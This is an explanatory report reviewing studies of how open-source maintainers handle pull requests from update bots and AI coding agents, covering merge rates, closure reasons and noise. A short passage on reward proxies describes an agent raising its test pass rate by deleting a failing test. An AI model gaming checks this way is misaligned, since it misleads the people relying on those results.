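# Why maintainers accept or reject automated pull requests, and what coding agents should learn from it

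## How pull requests are decided and who now sends automated ones

A pull request (PR) is a proposal to change a software project's code. Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can open a PR. Only people with write access, the project's maintainers, can merge it, which adds the change to the project, or reject it by closing it. Many maintainers are volunteers. For about a decade, some PRs have come from programs. The early ones came from bots that followed fixed rules. Since 2025, a large and growing number have come from coding agents, AI systems that plan a change, edit the files, run the tests and can open the PR themselves.

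Volunteers sometimes close automated pull requests that offer working improvements, as happened at the plotting library matplotlib with an agent's measured speed-up. This is partly because writing the code is only an early step in making a change, and people do most of the later steps.

### From issue to merge

Work often starts with an issue, a post on the project's page that reports a bug or asks for a feature. An issue is evidence that somebody wants the work done, but most PRs by agents don't link to one. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset of PRs by coding agents, lists 4,923 links to issues for 33,596 PRs in the better-known repositories, so at most about 15% of those PRs link to an issue. Some of the others surely answered a request that a maintainer made elsewhere, such as in a chat window, but a reader of the PR cannot always tell.

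The next parts are the patch, meaning the changed lines, and a description that explains them. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one pull request that the agent Devin sent to cal.com, an open-source scheduling tool. One function there took about six seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges, and Devin replaced its slow nested loop with a quicker lookup. The patch added 37 lines to one production file and deleted 24. It also included a new 49-line performance test. According to the description, the running time fell from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds, "85x faster". A footer named the person at the company who had requested the work.

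Opening a PR normally triggers continuous integration (CI), in which servers build the changed code and run the project's automated tests, often with style checks as well. This takes almost no human attention. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. But CI only catches problems that someone has written a check for. In one PR quoted in the paper, a maintainer had to point out that the change targeted the project's main branch when it probably belonged on the development branch.

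Then a person reviews the change. At cal.com, a maintainer replied three minutes after Devin opened the PR and asked for a stricter test, with a limit of one second instead of two. About an hour later, a second maintainer approved the PR and the first one merged it. Nobody in the thread reported timing the function again, so the two maintainers apparently took the 85-fold speed-up on trust. Review can also take several rounds. Li and colleagues show a PR in which GitHub's agent, Copilot, responded to a reviewer's comment by pushing another change and replying, though not every agent could do this when the study's data were collected.

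After a PR is merged, maintainers have to fix its bugs and keep the code working indefinitely as everything around it changes, while the agent that wrote it has no further duty. Reviewing a PR also takes maintainers' time, even if they end up closing it. A patch that passes every test can still be more work than it is worth if the project did not need it.

### From update bots to coding agents

Dependency updaters were the first automated senders to become common. Most software relies on outside libraries, and tools such as Dependabot and Renovate check for new versions of them. When a release or security fix comes out, the tool automatically opens a PR that raises the version number in the project's files. The patch is often a line or two.

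Repair and refactoring bots came next and stayed far less common. A repair bot looks for a failing build or a known type of bug and proposes a patch. A refactoring bot tidies code without meaning to change what it does, for example by removing an unused variable. Li and colleagues say that rule-based tools as a group react to well-defined triggers, work within narrow limits and communicate through templates. This makes them predictable, so a maintainer who has seen several Dependabot PRs knows roughly what the next one will contain.

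Coding agents lack that predictability, because they take instructions in ordinary language and can attempt almost any change. Most of the research covers six of them: GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, Anysphere's Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Jules. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes a maintainer assigning Copilot an issue and the agent returning a PR, while Devin takes its tasks through the chat service Slack or a web page. In both cases a person requested the work, but it is hard to tell from the data whether that person has any standing in the project that receives the PR.

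### Whose account opens the pull request

Copilot, Devin and Jules open PRs under the agent's own bot account. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use an operator account, which belongs to the person who ran the agent. Qi and colleagues point out that a bot account does not merge its own work, so someone else has to, while an operator with write access can merge the agent's PR alone. In their data, the operator usually did.

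In 2025, most agent code seems to have entered projects through a single developer who both reviewed and merged it. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent PRs from May to July of that year by who reviewed and who edited them. In 78.9% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, one developer read the agent's code, made any needed fixes and merged it. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of merged agent PRs were merged within six minutes of opening, and that only 39.7% of all agent PRs drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's. The speed fits this pattern, since six minutes gives a stranger little time to understand a change but is plenty for someone who asked for it and watched the agent make it.

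A self-merge of this kind is weak evidence that a project welcomes agents' work, because the operator chose the task, knows what the result should look like and will maintain the code afterwards. A maintainer who gets a PR from a stranger has to work out what the change is for, whether the project wants it and whether the sender will answer questions. Only the stranger's PR tests social acceptability, meaning whether a project wants a change from this sender, in this form and with the review work it requires.

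The type of account is only a rough guide to whether a PR was invited. An operator may be an outsider to the repository, and a bot account may be working for an insider. The cal.com PR looks like an example of the second case, since the name in its footer appears to match the maintainer who merged it. Studies that split PRs by account type get closer to the right comparison than those that pool all PRs, but they still mix invited and uninvited work.

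### The AIDev dataset

Most of the recent evidence comes from the AIDev dataset. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) describe its first release in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They found agents' PRs by searching GitHub for marks that the agents leave behind.

| Agent | Account that opens the PR | Mark used in the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Bot | Branch name starting with "copilot/", plus a check of the account name |
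| Devin | Bot | Name of the bot account |
| Codex | Operator | Branch name starting with "codex/" |
| Cursor | Operator | Branch name starting with "cursor/" |
| Claude Code | Operator | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" |
| Jules | Bot | Not yet included |

The method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it misses some automated PRs. If an operator renames the branch or deletes the co-author line, the PR drops out of the dataset and may end up in a study's "human" comparison group. Russo acknowledges this, calling the human label "an inference by exclusion".

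The dataset has grown fast. The first release held 456,535 PRs up to 22 June 2025. The 2026 release holds 932,791 PRs up to 1 August 2025, from five agents in 116,211 repositories. Version 4, which Qi and colleagues use, adds Jules and holds 2.7 million PRs up to 24 October 2025.

Researchers rarely analyse the full dataset. Many GitHub repositories are personal experiments with one author and no users, so most studies keep only those with more than 100 stars (GitHub users star a project to bookmark it). This filter leaves 33,596 PRs in 2,807 repositories from the 2026 release, under 4% of the total, and 71,677 PRs from version 4. Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596, about 65%, so an average over "agents" in this subset is mostly an average over Codex and the people who ran it.

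The usual outcome measure is the acceptance rate, which is the number of merged PRs divided by the number of closed PRs, merged or not. Excluding PRs that are still open changes the result considerably. Ehsani and colleagues divide Copilot's merged PRs by all the PRs it opened and get 43%. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, exclude open PRs and get 55% for the same agent in the same dataset.

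Some PRs go unmerged because their own authors close them, not because a maintainer rejects them. Nakashima and colleagues found such PRs, including one whose author wrote that it was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." A low acceptance rate can therefore reflect people trying out a new tool as well as projects rejecting its work.

### How many there are now

AIDev's latest snapshot is more than a year old, and the volume has grown sharply since. GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October, counts 110 million PRs in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft. That is about six times the March figure, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), and agents' share of all PRs rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. At September's pace, agents open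 as many PRs roughly every six hours as AIDev's whole 2026 release contains.

The comparison is loose because GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, while AIDev covers only public ones. GitHub also counts only the agents it can detect, so its figure is a minimum, as Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. The same data may also be relevant to review, because 87% of agent-started PRs change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

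The share looks smaller for public repositories alone. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a tracker of public GitHub, found agents' marks on 21% of the PRs it sampled, in data running to 31 October 2026. On that last day, 19.8% of public PRs carried Claude's mark. In AIDev's 2026 subset, Claude Code accounted for 459 of 33,596 PRs, a little over 1%. The two sources detect agents differently and the tracker's figures are partly estimates, but method alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Most of the published findings cover 2025 versions of agents, in a mix that no longer exists. The findings about maintainers will probably stay accurate longer than those about any particular agent's skill.

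Rule-based bots still send many pull requests. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counted 403,000 PRs from Dependabot and 120,000 from Renovate over 30 days, compared with 88,943 from Copilot and fewer than 3,000 each from Devin and Jules. Counting by bot account misses PRs from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which look like their operators' own.

### Reward signals and proxies

Developers train coding agents partly by having them attempt tasks and using a program to score the attempts. Training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The score, called the reward signal, is usually a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what people actually want. For example, a developer who wants a working login page might reward an agent for the share of tests that pass. The agent could raise that share by repairing the page or by deleting the failing test.

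Hiding the tests prevents that trick. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from 2,294 real GitHub issues, scores each fix with tests that the agent never sees. Other benchmarks score a measured speed-up. Neither score includes the hour that a maintainer spends on the patch, or whether the project wanted it. Whether the patch was merged is a better measure of both, since a person with authority over the code had to agree to it, and Qi and colleagues treat the merge as a repository's score for the patch. But a merge is still a proxy, because the data records "merged" both for an operator who merges an agent's work after three minutes and for the two maintainers at cal.com who read the patch and asked for a stricter test.

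## Why developers complained about bots before coding agents

Developers complained about automated pull requests years before coding agents existed. The bots of that time mostly raised version numbers, so their pull requests contained little code to criticize. The complaints were largely about how often the bots acted, when they acted and whether anyone had asked them to. Most of the research dates from 2017 to 2023, and its merge rates apply to the bots and projects of those years.

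### Noise

*Don't Disturb Me* (Wessel, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 21 people who had worked with bots on pull requests, 18 of whom maintained projects. It sorts their answers into 25 challenges. Noise was the most common, raised by 12 of the 21, and was part of many of the others. Noise means bot activity that developers experience as unwanted interruption or excess information, so what counts as noise depends on the reader. A long test coverage report may help a newcomer but annoy a maintainer who has seen hundreds of them.

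Eight interviewees complained about how often bots acted and when. Some bots opened one PR after another or left dozens of comments in a row. Even a single comment could come at a bad moment. One maintainer gave the example of a bot that welcomes contributors. If its comment appears within a second or two, the contributor is still on the page and loses nothing. If it appears three minutes later, they get a notification, assume somebody has a question, and find only the bot's comment when they return.

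Five people objected to long comments, some full of graphics, which could interrupt a conversation between a maintainer and a contributor. Four described bots doing things nobody had asked for. Several bots in one repository made all of this worse, and one interviewee recalled 30 of them commenting independently. Developers then missed important comments from people among the automated ones.

Developers' own remedies were modest. Some stopped watching the repository, which also silenced useful notifications and did nothing to reduce the noise for everyone else. Others changed the bot's settings so that it acted less often or stopped commenting. After contributors complained, one maintainer who also builds bots rewrote the bot's messages and changed when it could act.

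The interviewees had probably encountered more noise than most developers, because the researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about bots on Twitter and from repositories with at least three bots. But an earlier and larger survey by members of the same group, published in 2018, found similar complaints. Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* that 205 contributors and 23 maintainers answered the survey's open questions about the difficulties of working with bots. Some found the feedback poor or incomplete, and others mentioned noise or not knowing how to interact with the bot.

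Members of the group then designed a remedy, a "mediator" bot that gathers the other bots' messages into one summary and keeps only the latest entry from each. They also moved all bot activity to a separate tab, away from the human conversation. To develop the idea, they asked 32 practitioners to complete an unfinished story about such a bot. *Bots for Pull Requests* (2022) lists 22 design strategies from these sessions. The sessions are good evidence of what practitioners wanted, but they don't show how many interruptions the design would prevent. The design also deals only with comments, so it wouldn't reduce the number of unwanted PRs a maintainer has to handle.

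### Longer waits and fewer merges

*Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treated 20.6 million PRs from January 2019 to May 2020. Bots opened about a third of them.

| | Bots' PRs | Humans' PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 37.38% | 72.53% |
| Average time until a person merged it | 10.09 hours | 14 minutes |
| Average time until the first human response | 12.3 hours | 13 minutes |
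| With at least one human comment | 2.22% | 23.36% |
| Average lines added | 673 | 4,280 |

The bots' PRs were much smaller, which should have made them quicker to review. The paper's explanation draws on *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020), an earlier experiment in which Wyrich and three other researchers gave a student development team a bot that tidied its code for 41 days. The team merged 10 of the bot's 14 PRs and rejected none, but the other four were still open at the end because few people felt responsible for reviewing them. Unlike a human author, the bot could not keep asking colleagues for a review. Wyrich and colleagues connect this with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when somebody else could do it. Ignoring a bot also has no immediate social consequences.

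That may well be part of the reason, but the 20.6 million PRs can't confirm it, as the authors acknowledge. Most of the bots' PRs updated dependencies while the humans' PRs made many kinds of changes, and updates may simply be less urgent. An average of 14 minutes also suggests that many people were merging their own work or a close colleague's, much as operators did with agents' PRs in 2025. The gap in waiting times is also small relative to how much they vary, at only 0.13 standard deviations for merging and 0.06 for the first response, so the two groups mostly overlap.

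The 37% is hard to compare with later acceptance rates. Wyrich and colleagues divided merged PRs by all PRs, including those still open, so a neglected PR lowers the rate as much as a rejected one. Many of the closed PRs were also closed by the bots themselves.

### Why a closed update is rarely a rejection

Suppose a library releases a new version every week, and a maintainer deals with updates once a month. Dependabot opens a PR for the first version. A week later it closes that PR as superseded, meaning that it has opened a newer one to replace it. By the end of the month it has opened four PRs and closed three, and the maintainer merges the fourth. The acceptance rate is 25%, although the maintainer took the update as soon as they looked at it. The other PRs were superseded because nobody acted on them in time, not because anyone judged the code, which perhaps nobody read.

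*On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) measured how common this was, using 13,003 merged or closed security updates from 2,904 JavaScript projects between June 2017 and April 2020. The projects merged 65.42% of them, mostly within a day. To find out why the others had closed, one researcher read the discussions on nearly all of the unmerged PRs, and another checked a sample.

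| Why the PR closed unmerged | Share |
|---|---|
| A newer update superseded it | 50.8% |
| The project had already made the update | 30.1% |
| The project no longer used the dependency | 6.6% |
| Another dependency required a different version | 6.4% |
| Tests failed | 3.2% |
| Dependabot made an error | 1.4% |
| The PR broke a project rule, such as signing a contributor agreement | 1.1% |
| Unknown | 0.4% |

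Dependabot closed almost all of the unmerged PRs itself, and people closed only about 6%. If only the closures by people count as rejections, projects accepted about 97% of the updates that a person decided on. That figure is too high, because a maintainer who doesn't want an update can leave the PR open until Dependabot closes it. But some of the closures by people weren't refusals. Alfadel and colleagues looked at 15 PRs that one project had closed over its contributor agreement, and found that a maintainer had applied eight of the updates by hand.

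Greenkeeper, an earlier update bot, did worse. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) found that the 2,578 JavaScript projects that received its PRs merged only 32% of them. These projects upgraded 1.6 times as often as 1,273 projects that used no such tool, though projects that install an update bot probably care more about updates to begin with.

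Developers had reason to be careful, because 24% of builds failed after a version change, and several projects reversed a merged upgrade within two or three days. The 62 developers who answered the survey worried most about updates breaking their code, understanding what an update would affect, and the work of adapting to it. A passing build didn't remove those worries, and projects with continuous integration merged 32% of the PRs, compared with 26% in projects without it.

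*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He et al., 2022) examined 502,752 routine Dependabot updates in 1,823 projects. The projects merged 70.13% of them, with a median wait of about four hours. That merge rate is about twice the one in the 2017 comparison, but the two can't be compared directly. The 2022 study included only projects that had already merged at least ten Dependabot PRs, while a single Greenkeeper PR was enough to get a project into the 2017 comparison. Merge rates also varied by bot. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* (Erlenhov et al., 2022) found that, in 93 projects with data up to March 2021, 76% of Renovate's PRs were merged, compared with only 17% of those from Depfu, a smaller bot.

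Dependabot tried to ease the fear of breakage with a compatibility score, the percentage of test runs that passed when other projects made the same update. He et al. found that projects merged 30% of the updates that scored below 80%, and more than 80% of those that scored 95% or higher. Maintainers may have acted on the score, or their own tests may have failed on the same updates. But only 3.4% of PRs had a score, and about a quarter lacked release notes explaining what had changed in the library.

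About 43% of the projects changed at least one of the settings that control how much Dependabot sends. In 336 projects, developers made it check for updates less often, and others told it to ignore particular packages. Developers removed Dependabot altogether from 206 projects (11.3%). Only 27 of these projects recorded why. Nine of those blamed the volume of notifications, and one developer described "going mad with dependabot alerts which are annoying and pointless". Yet 141 of the 206 switched to another bot or automated their updates some other way, so most still wanted the updates.

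### Recommendations that nobody asked for

Projects had generally chosen to use these update bots. *Sorry to Bother You* (Brown and Parnin, 2019) tested a bot that sent PRs to projects that hadn't asked for them. Each PR recommended Error Prone, a tool that catches common mistakes in Java code, by adding it to the project's build. Brown and Parnin compared the design to a telemarketer because every project got the same message and the bot couldn't answer questions.

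They sent 52 PRs and watched them for a week. Two projects merged the change, ten closed it and forty never replied. One of the two later removed the tool because it had caused problems with the build.

The reasons had little to do with Error Prone itself, which several respondents liked. Eight comments mentioned broken builds, most of which failed because the tool found errors in the project's existing code and stopped it from compiling. Five developers complained that the bot had disrupted the layout of a configuration file, and one of them could no longer see what the change was. Another asked for a report of real errors in their own code instead of the generic example. Running the tool on each project first would have produced that report and shown which builds would fail.

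Brown and Parnin suggest that a recommendation bot could fix the errors its tool reports, and they cite Repairnator as a bot that offers developers patches. A repair bot has less to explain, because a project with a failing build can already see why someone might send a patch, whereas a recommendation bot has to explain why its suggestion is useful. Brown and Parnin's follow-up, *Sorry to Bother You Again* (2020), is a preliminary study of "actionable" recommendations, which developers can apply directly. In a talk published by It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), Brown reported that survey respondents from different companies preferred these to static advice. This is a stated preference, though, and the original 52 PRs were also actionable, since a maintainer only had to merge them.

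GitHub flagged the bot's first account within hours, so Brown and Parnin sent the PRs from an account that looked like a person's. They also cited research suggesting that bots do better when they appear human. Only 4% of the PRs succeeded, but it's unclear whether the disguise helped because nobody sent the same PRs from an openly labelled bot.

Four of the people Wessel and colleagues interviewed named bots impersonating developers as a problem, and Wikipedia forbids the practice. If disguising a bot does raise its merge rate, the extra merges are poor evidence that a project welcomes automated changes, because the maintainers didn't know they were accepting one.

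### Which remedies had evidence behind them

Developers asked for four features in particular: a say in whether a bot may act, settings to control it, limits on how much it sends, and batching, which puts several updates into one PR. The evidence mostly covers what people requested and which settings they changed, and rarely includes a count of complaints before and after.

The case for making bots opt-in is strong but indirect. Projects merged about two thirds of the updates from Dependabot, which they had generally chosen to use, and 4% of the PRs from Brown and Parnin's uninvited bot. Much of that gap surely comes from the broken builds. A cleaner example is Orthographic Pedant, a bot that searched GitHub for typos and opened PRs to correct them. Typo fixes are small and easy to check, but one of Wessel and colleagues' interviewees said that developers complained because they had never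 allowed the bot into their projects: "people want to have agency, they want to have a choice." This is only one person's account, but it is hard to attribute these complaints to the quality of the code.

There is plenty of evidence that developers want to configure bots. Half of the 131 developers in He and colleagues' survey had adjusted Dependabot to make it less noisy. Preferences also differ too much for one default to suit everybody. According to *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste* (2023), developers generally preferred bots with little autonomy, but more experienced developers tended to want more. But maintainers have to do the configuring. Four of the 2021 interviewees found it difficult to fit a bot to their project, and about a fifth of He and colleagues' respondents said that Dependabot couldn't be configured to suit their projects.

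Rate limits have a more mixed record, even though some projects turned to them again in 2026 to deal with coding agents. Dependabot allows five open PRs at a time by default. In He and colleagues' data, 36% of configurations set a higher limit and only 2% a lower one. But 62.5% of the changes developers made to the limit after the first 90 days lowered it, so opinion seems to have shifted with experience. In the discussions that Erlenhov et al. analysed, developers didn't mind a large number of PRs as such, but they did mind when too many seemed irrelevant. This may explain the mixed record, since a limit reduces the number of open PRs without making them more relevant.

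Bots can also send fewer PRs by waiting before they open one. In July 2025, GitHub gave Dependabot a "cooldown" setting, which holds back an update until the new version has been out for a set number of days, and listed less noise among its benefits. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular repositories by the end of April 2026. But security was a motive in 83 of the 92 adoptions whose reasons the researchers could establish. These projects wanted time for others to discover malicious releases, so the number of adopters is weak evidence of how much noise bothered developers.

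Batching was the most requested feature, wanted by 29 of the 84 developers whose wishes He and colleagues categorised. Of the 27 projects that explained why they had dropped Dependabot, 7 gave its lack of batching as a reason. Of the 206 projects that left Dependabot, 122 moved to Renovate, which already offered batching. Renovate also had the highest merge rate in Erlenhov et al.'s comparison. But it offered automatic merging and finer settings too, so its results can't be attributed to batching alone, and He and colleagues say it was unclear whether Renovate's features worked in practice. Developers wanted safe updates batched together and risky ones kept separate, so that they could review the risky ones more carefully.

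## How often agents' pull requests are merged and why the rest are closed

Published merge rates for coding agents' pull requests in 2025 range from 54% to 84%. Much of that spread comes from differences in which pull requests the researchers counted, so no single figure describes agents in general.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison with people's own work. It matches 567 PRs that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers wrote without an agent for the same 157 projects. The projects merged 475 of the Claude Code PRs (83.8%) and 516 of the others (91.0%). The median time to merge was a little over an hour in both groups.

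In the matching, Watanabe and colleagues also dropped 176 Claude Code PRs because they couldn't find enough human PRs by the same author in the same repository. This excludes anyone whose only contribution to a project came from an agent, so the 83.8% mostly covers PRs from people who were already contributing there.

### Why the rates differ

The other studies draw on AIDev, and even for a single agent their merge rates differ by up to 21 percentage points. Nakashima and colleagues' set is the broadest and includes every closed PR from repositories with at least 100 stars. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) raised the threshold to 500 stars and dropped PRs on which only bots had commented. The paper calls the remaining 9,799 PRs human-reviewed, and projects merged 6,179 of them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*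 (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counted 9,428 closed PRs in popular Python repositories, up to 20 November 2025.

| Share of closed PRs that projects merged | Nakashima and colleagues: 100 stars or more | Peralta and colleagues: 500 stars or more | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.8% | 71.0% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 61.0% | 75.8% |
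| Devin | 55.5% | 53.6% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 55.0% | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| All five | 76.8% | 63.1% | 77.4% |

Codex has the highest merge rate or a close second in every column of the table, but the other agents' order varies between columns, so the table doesn't reliably show which agent writes better code. In Nakashima and colleagues' data, Codex's merge rate is slightly above the 82.6% for human PRs.

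Including or excluding Codex can change a result a lot, because Codex is so common and its PRs are merged so often. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports that projects rejected 46.41% of agents' bug fixes (1,497 of 3,225). *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) puts the share at 26.1%. Both teams used the same part of AIDev, and their counts for Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code agree exactly. But Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex because its label didn't show what the agent had contributed to a fix. Adding Codex's 3,539 merges and 616 rejections lowers the rejection rate from 46.4% to 28.6%. Alam and colleagues also included 726 open PRs in the total, which lowers the rate to 26.1%.

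The star threshold also affects the merge rate. The overall rate in Peralta and colleagues' sample is 14 points lower than in the broader set. Codex makes up a smaller share of their sample, but this explains only about 4 of those points. Most of the drop comes from Codex's own merge rate, which falls from 86% to 71%. A project with more stars probably has more maintainers who can object, and the person running the agent is less likely to own it.

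The person who submits an agent's PR often also decides whether to merge it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the submitter had merged 77.51% of merged agent PRs, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones. Russo found that agents' PRs were about three times as likely as human ones to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. Copilot and Devin can't benefit from this in the same way, because they use bot accounts. Their PRs also come less often from the account of an owner, member or collaborator of the repository. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, checked who had opened the agent PRs that people commented on. PRs from these insiders received between 38% and 51% of the comments for Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, but only 1% for Copilot and 7% for Devin.

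Agents' PRs are also merged more often for some kinds of work than others. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation PRs, 64% of their bug fixes, and 55% of their performance changes, the lowest rate of any category. (These rates count open PRs as unmerged.) All five agents had a higher merge rate for documentation than for fixes. Devin's, for example, was 71% for documentation and 43% for fixes. A study of fixes alone will therefore report a lower merge rate than a study of all the same agents' PRs.

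All of these rates may be higher than the rate across open source as a whole. Yoshioka and colleagues point out that AIDev leaves out repositories that prohibit AI-generated PRs, where the merge rate would be close to zero.

### What reviewers objected to

Four teams read samples of PRs that had closed without merging to find out why. Peralta and colleagues classified 353 rejections, with two people reading each one. They counted a rejection as an agent failure if a failing check, a failing test or a reviewer's comment showed that the change didn't work. They found 126 agent failures (35.7%). Another 110 PRs (31.2%) closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication, long inactivity or having been opened only as a test. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason.

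The other teams used finer categories. Abujadallah and colleagues sorted 306 rejected fixes into 14 reasons in four groups: the fix was no longer relevant, the implementation was wrong, it caused technical problems such as failed tests, or the agent's provider had a fault. Alam and colleagues found 12 causes in 326 fixes. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 PRs of all kinds across the five agents, and 562 were still accessible. The table below regroups the reasons from these studies under common headings.

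| Reason for closing | Peralta and colleagues (353 PRs) | Abujadallah and colleagues (306 fixes) | Ehsani and colleagues (562 PRs) | Alam and colleagues (326 fixes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete change | 35.7%, including failed tests | 9.8% | 6.0% | 15.3% |
| Failed tests, build or deployment | Included above | 6.9% | 17.6% | 23.3% |
| Duplicate or superseded | 31.2%, including abandoned and other | 5.9% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
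| Unwanted or low priority | No separate category | 1.3% | 4.3% | 12.9% |
| Abandoned | Included with duplicates | 17.3% | 40.6%, including silent | 14.7% |
| Silent, or no clear reason | 33.1% | 49.3% | Included with abandoned | 8.6% |
| Other | Included with duplicates | 9.5% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

Some PRs could fit in more than one row. Abujadallah and colleagues report eight cases of a "wrong approach" in which the team had solved the issue another way, and Ehsani and colleagues might have called some of these duplicates. Alam and colleagues' category for low-priority issues includes bugs that later code changes had fixed.

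Even so, bad code accounts for only a minority of all closures in every sample. The first two rows add up to 17% for Abujadallah and colleagues, 24% for Ehsani and colleagues, 36% for Peralta and colleagues and 39% for Alam and colleagues. Among closures with a known reason, the share rises to 33% for Abujadallah and colleagues, 42% for Alam and colleagues and 53% for Peralta and colleagues.

Alam and colleagues describe a typical failure of this kind at Azure's CloudShell project. An agent tried to fix a version mismatch between software modules and pushed several more commits when reviewers responded. The tests kept failing, and a maintainer eventually closed the PR.

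A PR closed as a duplicate is harder to interpret, because the agent's work may have been merged through another PR. Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who closed a PR in favour of another that "consolidates all GFQL code changes into a single PR". Dependabot similarly closes an old update when a newer one replaces it. In other cases, somebody else had already fixed the bug. An agent could avoid some duplicates by searching the project's open PRs before it starts.

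Closures for inactivity are mostly due to the settings of one agent, Devin, which can close its own PRs after a week without activity. Nakashima and colleagues attribute 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity, so samples with more Devin PRs contain more abandoned work. Devin accounted for 32% of the closed fixes that Alam and colleagues sampled from but only 15% of those they read, so their figure of 14.7% for inactivity is probably too low. As with Dependabot's updates, maintainers may also have let some of these PRs time out because they didn't want them.

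In 26 of Abujadallah and colleagues' cases, the agent became unreachable, hit a usage limit or never produced any code. These service failures are weak evidence of the quality of its patches, but a maintainer still had to deal with an empty or unfinished PR.

Few maintainers wrote that they didn't want a change, and even fewer objected to AI itself. At the chat company Mattermost, maintainers closed a Claude Code PR that was technically correct but didn't address the bottlenecks that mattered to them. Watanabe and colleagues found one closure among 92 that cited a lack of confidence in AI-generated code, and Nakashima and colleagues found about one among 545. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a share of 1.8%. These are minimum figures, because a maintainer who distrusts agents may close the PR without saying so.

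### Closures without a reason

The share of closures left unexplained varies even more across studies than the merge rate does. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 69.0% of agents' rejected PRs, and Watanabe and colleagues found none for 59 of 92 (64.1%). The share was 38.8% among security-related PRs and below 9% in Alam and colleagues' study.

One likely cause is that the two teams used different evidence. Nakashima and colleagues looked for a reason in the review discussion. Alam and colleagues, who spent about 100 hours on their analysis, also examined the code, the commit history and any linked issues, so they could discover that another PR had fixed the same bug even if nobody had mentioned it.

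Searching harder for why a PR was closed can also turn up a reason that wasn't the real one. Alam and colleagues attribute 50 of 91 closed Codex fixes to failed tests and list none as closed without a rationale. They write that reviewers had named the failing tests. This is hard to reconcile with the security study, where 56.2% of Codex's rejections had no explanation, or with Nakashima and colleagues, who also found that Codex's closures were especially likely to be unexplained. If the people labeling the closures sometimes relied on a failed check alone, they may have found a problem with the PR that wasn't the reason for closing it.

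Rejected human PRs often lack an explanation too. Nakashima and colleagues found none for 62.4% of the 109 in their sample, and with so few PRs, the gap of about seven points between human and agent PRs could easily be chance.

Many unexplained closures probably involved no maintainer. Nakashima and colleagues tested simple rules for detecting unexplained closures automatically. The best rule overall was to select PRs that their own author had closed within seven days, but it was only moderately accurate. Some of these authors were probably trying out an agent and had nobody to explain the closure to.

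*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the PRs they had labelled as AI "slop" without any comment or review. Some projects have a policy of not replying to such PRs, which may explain this.

When a project merges or closes a pull request without comment, it's often hard to tell why from the patch itself. Qi and colleagues compared Copilot's performance fixes that projects had merged or closed without comment. The merged and closed fixes were similar in size and description, but the merged ones had gone to repositories that accepted more agent pull requests in general.

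### How the reasons change an agent's failure rate

In Peralta and colleagues' dataset, 1,567 of Devin's 3,380 pull requests were closed without being merged, a rejection rate of 46.4%. Devin looks much worse than Codex, whose rejection rate was 29.0%.

But the two agents' pull requests were rejected for different reasons. In the hand-coded sample, 37 of Devin's 153 rejections (24.2%) were clear agent failures, compared with 54 of 113 for Codex (47.8%). If 24.2% holds for all 1,567 of Devin's rejections, about 379 were agent failures. Excluding the workflow and silent closures leaves those 379 failures and 1,813 merges, a failure rate of 17.3% (379 ÷ 2,192). The same calculation gives 16.3% for Codex, so nearly all of the gap between the two disappears.

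This assumes that a silent closure tells us nothing. Other assumptions give higher rates.

| What counts as a failure | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Every closure | 46.4% | 29.0% |
| Agent failures and all silent closures | 32.2% | 25.3% |
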